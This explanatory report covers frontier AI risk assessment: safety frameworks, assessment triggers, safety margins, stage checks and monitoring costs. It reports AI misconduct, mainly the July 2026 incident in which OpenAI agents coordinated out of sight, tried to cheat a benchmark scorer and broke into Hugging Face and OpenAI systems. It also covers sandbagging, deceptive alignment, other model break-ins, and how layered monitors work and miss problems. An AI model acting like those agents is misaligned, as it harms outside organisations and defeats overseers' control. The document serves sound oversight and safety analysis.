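# Continuous risk assessment in AI development and its trade-off with deployment speed

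## Assessing risk through a model's life, and why it takes time

Risk assessment in AI development means estimating what harm an AI model could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be, in order to decide whether to keep training the model, use it or release it. It matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build such models, and each has published a frontier safety framework, a policy on how the company assesses severe risks and what it will do at stated levels of capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour by models.

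Risk assessment takes staff, computing power and weeks of calendar time, and developers compete partly on how soon they release, so there is a trade-off between assessment and speed. The size of that trade-off depends on what developers assess, when they assess it, and how unfavorable results affect the schedule.

### From pretraining to later updates

Development starts with pretraining, in which a neural network gains general knowledge and skill by learning to predict huge quantities of text and other data. Nobody outside the company uses the model at this stage, but a thief could copy its weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model, and run it without any safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as security for its weights, filters on its use, monitoring, or training that shapes its behaviour. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for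 Frontier AI Safety* (2023) therefore recommended assessing risk before training begins as well as before release. Developers would first test earlier or similar models to see how dangerous abilities grow with size, then test the new model at checkpoints during training. They could pause or adjust the run depending on the results.

In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model attempts tasks, often with tools such as a web browser or a computer terminal, and gets a reward signal when it succeeds. It may learn to earn the reward in ways its developer did not intend. Some problems that arise at this stage are hard to find later. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, gives the example of deceptive alignment in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), its comparison of company policies. A deceptively aligned model appears to share its developer's aims when watched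 but secretly pursues others. METR argues that developers can detect and address this only during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, before or without public release. The model may now write the company's code and handle its confidential data, so an error or a concealed aim could do real damage. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, stress that a model can cause harm even if no outside customer ever uses it. They add that companies may keep some dangerous systems in-house, and that tests of public products reveal little about those systems.

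Next, in a limited release, the developer gives access to chosen outside customers or testers, sometimes with fewer restrictions than the public will get. The new risk is that one of them misuses the model. The developer can still withdraw it fairly easily, and the UK paper advised small or reversible deployments before large or irreversible ones. After general release, far more people will look for a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, and abilities that the developer missed often come to light only after millions of people have used the model. The developer can go further and publish the weights, which nobody can then recall.

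The risk also changes after launch. A developer may fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrower set of data) or connect it to new tools. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that old safeguards may fall short even if the model stays the same, because outsiders can invent new attacks or build better scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan and use tools).

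OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out measures in roughly this order: sealed-off test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use the model, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale once outsiders use it.

### Risk assessment, evaluation, audit and safety case

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous or relevant to danger. Risk assessment needs such tests but has to go beyond them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that evaluation results show what a model can do and cannot express risk by themselves. If a model scores well on hard questions about dangerous pathogens, for example, one would still want to know which parts of weapons production it helps with, for which weapons and which kinds of people, how much it helps them, and what could stop them from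 getting that help or stealing the weights. Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, raises these questions in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (2024).

In established practice, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers write down a risk tolerance in that form, such as less than X% chance of $Y million in damage per year. Developers who cannot quantify severity could instead set a probability for a described scenario, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

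Multiplying severity by probability fails when a deployment carries even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that the severity then appears infinite, so a small probability does not offset it. British safety regulation avoids this problem by requiring risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". But much of what an AI developer gives up to lower risk further is time, so applying the rule still means deciding how much delay is reasonable.

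An audit gives other people grounds for confidence. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures properties of a model or an organisation, from verification, which checks whether a claim is true. They propose audits that combine the two, led by an independent party with deep access to non-public information. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer can complete a risk assessment and conclude that the risk is too high, but it has a safety case only if it can support the claim that the system is safe enough.

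Assessment is continuous here if the developer repeats it whenever the model, its safeguards or its use changes enough to cast doubt on the previous conclusion. Tests need not run all the time, but a single test before launch is not enough, however thorough. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and treat the finding as void when one of them fails. They also propose deep reviews at intervals for matters that change slowly, such as governance, another deep review after a new release or a serious incident, and software to monitor whatever changes from day to day. The frameworks differ on how often developers must test.

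### Where the time goes

Much of the time goes into elicitation, the effort to draw out everything a model can do. A model that fails a task at first may succeed with better instructions, more attempts, extra tools or a little further training, and a patient attacker will try all of these. The UK government therefore suggested letting outside evaluators fine-tune a model and giving them versions without safety measures. It also expected evaluators to need more time as models became riskier or more complex. Stelling and colleagues add that a model might hide an ability, which is called sandbagging, so a low score could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it is hiding it.

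Red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, depends on people's time. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside red-teamers successive snapshots of the model over several months, according to the company's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, is due to have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). These figures give an order of magnitude at best, since Apollo's team is asking whether models could work covertly against their developer, a much wider question than whether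 one product is ready.

When tests reveal a problem, the developer has to build a safeguard and then test again, since the safeguard may not work. How much this delays the work depends on which capability threshold the model reaches. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, that calls for stronger safeguards or a new decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, regardless of release plans. A missing safeguard can therefore block a launch at the High threshold and training at the Critical one. Review adds more time because an internal group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership then approves or rejects them.

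Some of this work can be done without delaying deployment. Campos and colleagues argue that developers can do most of the preparation before the final training run. They can model the risks, set the limits, choose the indicators and use scaling laws (the regular relation between a model's size and its performance) to forecast which safeguards they will need. Only the measurements and open-ended red-teaming would then have to wait until the real model exists. GPT-4o's red-teamers did part of their work while the model was still training, so not all of the months they spent added delay. The forecasting is the weakest part of this approach. Karnofsky suspects that well-grounded answers about some dangerous abilities may be out of reach until there are models that clearly have them. If he is right, developers will have to do the hardest part of the work when they most want to release the model.

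Hours spent on tests are therefore a poor measure of the trade-off. Assessment trades off against speed only if a bad, late or missing result can lead to a hold, which is a decision to delay or pause training, restrict internal deployment or withhold release. A result is bad if it shows more risk than the safeguards can handle, late if it arrives after the decision date, and missing if nobody ran the test. If none of these can lead to a hold, the company pays for evaluators but releases the model on the same day it would have without them.

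### The first frontier safety frameworks

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic piloted the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. In October, shortly before hosting the AI Safety Summit, the UK government published *Emerging Processes*, a list of nine kinds of optional practice. One of these, "responsible capability scaling", contains most of the elements that later frameworks share: assessing risk, setting thresholds in advance, committing to specific safeguards at each threshold, and preparing to pause if a model reaches a threshold without them. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to evaluate their models for severe risks and to put the necessary safeguards in place. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies by then, and the first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*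 (2024) covered only those three.

By the December 2025 edition there were twelve. More than half dated from that year, according to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, conditions for halting development in eight, and a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities in only seven. Nine said something about when evaluations take place. (Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, after this count.)

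Halting conditions differ in whether a missing evaluation result blocks a release. Under Microsoft's policy, as METR quotes it, the company will pause if it identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Amazon will withhold a model if evaluations reveal a dangerous capability that its safeguards cannot contain. Taken alone, neither condition covers an evaluation that is late or was never performed, so a developer in a hurry can benefit from not having the result. Naver, a South Korean internet company, says it should deploy only if safeguards have proven effective, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI similarly lets a developer proceed only once it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Under these two conditions, a missing result blocks the release.

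### The comparison with nuclear power and aviation

Engineers in nuclear power and aviation use probabilistic risk assessment. An event tree starts from something that goes wrong, such as a burst pipe, and follows each possible chain of consequences. A fault tree starts from the failure and works backward to its possible causes. By assigning probabilities to the branches, engineers can estimate the overall risk and compare it with a limit. In aviation, the regulator sets that limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to one in about 114,000 years of flight by a single aircraft.

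Some AI developers also use numerical thresholds, but for test results rather than expected harm. According to METR's comparison, xAI's policy allows deployment if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. Anyone with the test can check that figure. Converting it into an expected frequency of harm would require estimating who asks such questions and what they can do with the answers.

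AI developers also face a wider and less settled problem. Karnofsky notes that nuclear risk assessment deals with a specific, limited set of events that could damage the reactor core, while AI could in principle automate anything a human mind can do. In the older industries, safety practice grew out of accidents, and a certified aircraft design may fly for decades. A developer replaces a frontier model within months, the successor may have abilities that nobody predicted, and much of the assessment must be repeated. OpenAI acknowledges a similar difficulty, describing safety cases as an aspiration and saying that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

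Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They scored only documents, so a company's practice may be better or worse than its written policy. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Low scores are to be expected in a young field, but the novelty of AI cannot explain the gap between 18% and 54%, since some competitor had already put each of those commitments in writing.

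Karnofsky answers that waiting for a mature science of AI risk could take decades, and that companies should release rough policies early and revise them often, as they do with products. (He is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.) This seems reasonable given the alternatives, but revisions can weaken a policy as well as strengthen it. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened from one version to the next without clear justification. Without a log of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or is backing away from a commitment. An explicit risk tolerance would at least make it visible when a company backs away, but all twelve companies scored below 25% on that criterion.

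## When assessments are due: intervals, triggers and safety margins

Anthropic logs each revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so outsiders can follow how the company's assessment schedule changed from 2023 to 2026 and judge whether it improved or merely loosened. Every such schedule uses triggers, the conditions that make an assessment due. A trigger can be a date, a given amount of growth in effective compute, or an event.

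### Dates, compute and events

A time trigger makes an assessment due after a fixed interval, such as six months. Outsiders can easily check whether the deadline was met, but the interval stays the same however fast models are improving.

Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines a K-fold increase as the improvement in performance that would result from training the earlier model with K times the computation. A company that uses twice the computation and finds algorithms twice as efficient has therefore increased effective compute fourfold. Assessments triggered by effective compute come due sooner when progress speeds up. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, but models gain considerable ability afterwards from reinforcement learning and scaffolding. Anthropic had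 no metric for those later gains, so it used the number of months elapsed as a trigger instead.

An event trigger makes an assessment due after an event such as a new deployment, a jump in capability or an incident. It follows the risk most closely, but somebody has to notice the event and decide that it warrants an assessment. A public release is easy to notice, but developers may not detect a jump in capability until they run the assessment it should have triggered.

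In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gives several reasons to test early: signs of autonomous or deceptive abilities, a large jump over the previous model, or a planned deployment that would be hard to reverse. The Forum says developers can run automated tests that need few resources throughout training as leading indicators, then do a fuller assessment if the results jump. An unexpectedly low score should also be checked, since the test may be broken or the model may be sandbagging. Automated comparisons with earlier models take days. Assessing a model near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if something turns up.

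### The early compute rules

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, called for an assessment at every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for one at every twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for one at every sixfold increase. The table shows how many checkpoints each rule produces when a company scales up a hundredfold from a fully assessed model.

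| Developer | Increase between assessments | Checkpoints before 100x | Months between checkpoints at 9x a year | Months at 81x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2x | 6 (2x, 4x, 8x, 16x, 32x, 64x) | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic | 4x | 3 (4x, 16x, 64x) | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 6x | 2 (6x, 36x) | 9.8 | 4.9 |

The two growth rates come from an example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). If computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. If progress is twice as fast, effective compute grows as much in one year as it would have in two, or 81-fold. Anthropic does not claim to have measured these rates.

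OpenAI's rule gave three times as many checkpoints as Google DeepMind's, though six quick automated tests may well reveal less than two thorough assessments. Besides increases in compute, OpenAI also named a major algorithmic breakthrough as a trigger, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added a three-month interval to cover improvements made after pretraining.

When effective compute grows faster, a compute-based rule requires more frequent assessments, but a time-based rule does not. At ninefold annual growth, effective compute triples in the six months between assessments. At 81-fold annual growth, it increases ninefold in the same period, which is more than any of the three companies originally allowed.

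### The evaluation that finished three days late

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. In the same update, it lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that the extra days let its teams improve their elicitation and that the longer interval would prevent rushed work. According to the policy's change log, the three-month schedule had led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive tests and better methods.

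The company's review of that first year lends this some support. Some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer, or having it reason step by step. A team that must start the next round soon after finishing the last has little time to fix such gaps. (Anthropic thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low.)

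The review also covered the safety margin. Anthropic had intended its tests to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the current model and the level of concern. With an assessment at every fourfold increase, that would have left a factor of 1.5 for error. In one domain, however, Anthropic had not designed its evaluations to establish the buffer, and it admitted that its techniques could not predict one with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later. In its new policy, Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure and asked for informal forecasts of how much a model might improve before the next round of tests.

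A week's grace period would have covered a three-day overrun, so the case for doubling the interval depends on the quality of the tests. The evidence for that is Anthropic's own account of its work. The fourfold compute trigger remained, so the change affected the gains from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and scaffolding that effective compute did not capture. These gains were becoming more important at the time. A month earlier, OpenAI had released a preview of o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason before answering.

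Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used preliminary assessments to decide whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo full testing. A model met that description only after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. A smaller jump led to full testing only if the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, ordered it. Once full testing was due, the company aimed to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month, so the gap between full assessments could approach seven months. Anthropic could have gone further by requiring light automated tests every three months and a full assessment every six.

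A footnote outlined a better design. If a model fell just below a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. The interval between assessments would then shrink as the danger grew, but this too was left to the officer's discretion.

Stelling and colleagues had complained about companies that weakened commitments without clear justification. Anthropic did better by disclosing its lapses and giving reasons. These are good reasons for spacing out full assessments, but they don't explain why nothing was required in between.

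### Risk Reports and the 30-day coverage date

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. It appears to have still applied in mid-November, when Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no entry later than August on the company's policy page. This version contains no compute trigger. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report, its assessment of the overall risk from its models, every three to six months. Each report has a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication, and Anthropic does not promise complete information about anything after that date.

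The company's argument for the coverage date resembles its argument of 2024. It wants Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay useful for several months, which is easier if their writers don't have to incorporate last-minute changes. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) was published on 14 August with a coverage date of 15 July, the longest gap allowed. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic...* (2026), a guide to the report posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that the coverage date was before the release of Claude Opus 5. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the report, wrote that a lag of up to a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

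Assessments on a fixed schedule also miss lapses that nobody finds in time. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the August report, the filters had been missing from contractors' conversations for 11 months. That is longer than the maximum gap allowed between reports, and Anthropic had to downgrade a conclusion from February.

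Between reports, Anthropic relies on event triggers. When it publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of that model. It must do the same for an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than those it has already analysed. The model may have been in use for some time before that determination, and a slow determination postpones the deadline. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

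The release of Claude Mythos Preview tested an earlier wording of these rules. Anthropic made an early version available to its own staff on 24 February 2026, then announced the model on 7 April and gave access only to selected partners. It acknowledged that the model was significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the previous Risk Report. In a separate risk analysis, Anthropic judged the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models. It also reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and thought such errors tolerable at this level of capability but not for much more capable models.

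*Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* (2026), another LessWrong post, alleges that the company broke its own timing rule. The argument depends partly on when the model counted as publicly deployed, which is easy to dispute when only partners have access. Anthropic revised its rules on single-model analyses on 26 May, seven weeks after the announcement.

### Trigger points in other frameworks

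Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer makes a full assessment before placing a model on the market and runs lighter tests at trigger points throughout the model's life. The developer defines those points by criteria such as time, training computation, stage of development, who has access, or which tools the model can use, so the frequency of testing during training is largely up to the company. It must also update its report to the EU's AI Office when something undermines the original conclusions, such as further training, new tools or a serious incident. For its most capable models, it must provide an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, which is the same maximum interval as Anthropic's.

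OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework calls for an assessment when a new or updated deployment could plausibly reach a capability threshold and the existing safeguards were not designed for it. Examples include a new frontier model, an internal agent that substantially advances the frontier, and a decision to let customers fine-tune an existing model. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework combines regular evaluation with an "alert threshold", a score set low enough to give warning if a model might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests.

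Judgement has largely replaced the fixed compute multiples of 2023 and 2024. The change is technically justified, since pretraining compute captures less and less of what makes a model capable. But an outsider who knew a model's effective compute could work out when a fourfold rule required a test, whereas nobody outside the company can tell when a test is due under wording such as "significantly more capable" or "plausibly".

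Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since proposed a trigger that is less open to interpretation. Mathur (2026) reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wants the law to require developers to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they start training a new frontier model or deploy it internally. It is hard to dispute whether a training run has started, though companies could still argue over which models count as new.

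### How large a safety margin has to be

A safety margin is the gap between the capability level at which a developer acts and the level at which serious harm becomes plausible. It has to cover any capabilities models may gain before the next assessment.

METR's time horizon is one way to quantify this. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) over t months.

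| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7x | 2.8x | 3.4x |
| 7 months | 1.3x | 1.8x | 2.0x |

The last column applies to Anthropic's Risk Reports at their slowest publication rate. If reports are six months apart and each report's coverage ends 30 days before publication, the information in one report can be seven months old when the next appears.

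Suppose a developer wants stronger safeguards in place before any of its models can do tasks that take a person 40 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, a developer that tests every three months has to act when the horizon reaches about 24 hours, and one that tests every six months has to act at about 14 hours. If the safeguards take three months to build, the developer that tests every six months has to start at about 8 hours or be ready to hold the model back until they are finished.

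A developer can test more often, start on safeguards earlier, or accept a hold on release when a result comes in late. Longer intervals save testing time but require a wider margin, which rises from 1.7x to 2.8x in this example. When Anthropic doubled its interval from three months to six in 2024, it dropped its numerical margin in the same revision. METR had not yet published its trend, so the downside of the extra three months was harder to see.

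In March 2025, METR found that the length of tasks AI models can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster rate, nearer four months, since 2024. Estimates made in 2026 have stayed close to the faster rate. A cautious developer should therefore plan for a doubling time of four months or less.

The measurements are much less certain than the arithmetic. In November 2025 METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at just under five hours, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. The top of that range is about eleven times the bottom, while the safety margin has to cover 2.8x growth over six months. METR's test set had too few long tasks to pin down the upper end, and this problem gets worse as models improve. The tasks are also mostly software work, so a doubling of the horizon need not mean twice as much help with a biological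 weapon. A particular dangerous ability may also appear suddenly while average ability rises smoothly.

Anthropic's safety margin on its threshold for automated research has already become thin. One way to meet the threshold is for the company to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with automation plausibly responsible for much of it. The August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR, which had seen the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

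Anthropic announced on 10 November, in an amended prospectus for investors, that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Less than four months had passed since the coverage date, and the next Risk Report was not due until February.

More frequent reports would have helped only in part, because much of the evidence lags behind events. Benchmark scores rise after the research that raised them is finished, and Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered the February report, had already recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators. Forecasts give earlier warning, and Anthropic can act before the results are in if it counts an expected doubling.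 But outsiders can hardly check the forecasts. METR said that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing some material, including forecasts of metrics for future models.

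## What is checked in training, internal use and public release

Besides a schedule, a developer needs checks that suit each stage of a model's development and deployment. In November 2026 OpenAI described its checks for three stages. During research, the company trains and tests a model in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. It then deploys the model internally, and later to people and organisations outside the company. OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next.

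### How OpenAI's checks change from stage to stage

In the research stage nobody yet knows how far to trust the model, so OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring. It trains frontier models on virtual machines inside a cluster with no internet connection. The company has teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out, which tests the sandbox against roughly the level of skill it has to contain. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, staff also track flags for misaligned behaviour from one training step to the next and use them in deciding whether to continue or change a run. If a flag becomes more common during training, the reward signal may be teaching the model something the developer did not intend. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case.

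Containment offers less protection in internal deployment because employees want the model to have broad access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's account, mentions access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI therefore relies more on the model's alignment, controls in the surrounding system and real-time monitoring. It watches mainly for agents that bypass security restrictions or send confidential data to unauthorised destinations.

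Once customers have access, OpenAI no longer chooses who gives the model its instructions. For its GPT-6.2 models, the company tested whether agents get around an explicit denial of permission, hide from users what kept them from finishing a task, expose sensitive data, or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents.

Safeguards against misuse need their own tests. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a few dozen harmful examples can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, and that "unlearned" knowledge may return after fine-tuning on a small data set. Developers test safeguards individually to locate weaknesses, and together because safeguards that work separately may fail in combination.

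OpenAI says it "may" review its decisions at each stage with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, so the group may not review some moves between stages.

Anthropic has publicly committed to publishing an analysis of a riskier internal model within 30 days, but staff may have used the model for weeks before outsiders can read it. OpenAI reviews a model before staff get access, which is the better order, but outsiders have to take the quality of the review on trust. A developer could review a model before internal use and publish the analysis soon afterwards.

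Companies have also differed on whether outsiders test a model before staff use it widely. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said outside evaluators had completed all their tests of scheming, cyber-offence and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) before broad internal deployment. Another said its external tests finished only afterwards.

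### Why assessment moved ahead of release

A model that has tools and works unattended for hours or days can affect people who have never used it. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares this to a new aircraft that falls on bystanders during a test flight. A check before launch assumes that the danger comes from giving the public access, which was reasonable when models could only answer questions but no longer is.

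Internal versions can also be more dangerous than public ones. Evaluators often use "helpful-only" variants, which lack the usual guardrails, because refusals would hide what the model can do. An intruder or an employee with bad intentions could misuse such a variant.

Models also help build their successors. Transformer notes that Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's code by June 2026, and that OpenAI had increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. A model in that position could falsify results or steer researchers towards dead ends, and a review of the finished successor might not reveal it. Such sabotage is conjecture, but developers increasingly depend on models for this work. That dependence could also lengthen the period between first internal use and release, because a company that is ahead may gain more from using its best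 model for its own research than from selling it.

### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of its models' hacking skills when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluation included GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual guardrails, and a more capable model that existed only for internal research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work in isolation.

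Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrusted AI, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many had tasks that a flaw in the benchmark made impossible. They began to look for a general way to cheat the automated scorer, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators concluded that the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks and took part anyway.

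The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. These details come from OpenAI's August report, as summarised in Diario TI's Spanish-language article *OpenAI*. OpenAI says the events did not affect customer data.

There was no launch decision for the research model, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it. The harm also arose from an assessment in which OpenAI had removed guardrails to measure an ability properly. The agents then used that ability on someone else's computers. More frequent testing creates more chances for this to happen, so tests need containment and monitoring as much as ordinary use does.

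OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running on this evaluation. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The monitors might have exposed that mistake.

The outside investigation was short and narrow. The three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read over a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They did not examine the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure or the company's planned fixes, so the public depends on OpenAI for information about both.

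Anthropic had similar trouble. It disclosed in late July that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during testing, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026).

### What monitoring costs

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for stronger safeguards: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI made its expanded monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

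Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute being monitored. Inference is the computation a model uses to produce output, as opposed to the computation that updates its weights. If monitored inference accounts for half of a training run's computation, monitoring raises the total by 10%. Press accounts put the increase at about 20% more computing power, which Constantin called "a fifth of the machine", but even if all of the run's computation were monitored inference, the monitors would use 20 units out of 120, which is a sixth.

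A ten-week run on a fixed number of chips would therefore take at most two weeks longer, and less if part of the computation needs no monitoring. A company with spare chips could avoid the delay by paying for more computation. Rebuilding the research environments may well have taken more time. OpenAI said the work had required substantial engineering and caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. Much of that work only has to be done once, while the monitoring overhead recurs with every run.

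False alarms also slow research. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule favours safety when the evidence is incomplete, but it interrupts research whenever staff cannot rule out a false alert in time. The total delay depends on how often that happens. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published how many false alerts have led to interventions.

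### From detection to shutdown

By late October OpenAI had arranged its monitoring in layers, starting with the checks that use the fewest resources. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* describes the sequence. Activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, flag anything suspicious. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer flags a concern, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. Diario TI adds that, for sensitive work, another automated step compares the transcript with network logs before the system determines whether to alert a person.

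OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag, which gives a rough measure of what the probes miss. If the reviewer finds three real problems in this sample, there are probably about 60 in all the unflagged activity. The estimate leaves out problems that the reviewer also misses. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, go straight to the reviewer.

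OpenAI then replayed the recorded July incident with the new monitors switched on. The monitors alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to Business Today. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation of this result. The replay is also an easy test, because OpenAI had studied the incident beforehand and because recorded agents cannot change their behaviour to avoid a monitor.

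A real incident in September is better evidence, though the figures are again OpenAI's own. During a training run, a model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, which left staff unsure whether to stop it. The August rule allowed half an hour for that decision, but NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that staff took about two and a half hours to shut the run down by hand. OpenAI then paused work on its most capable models.

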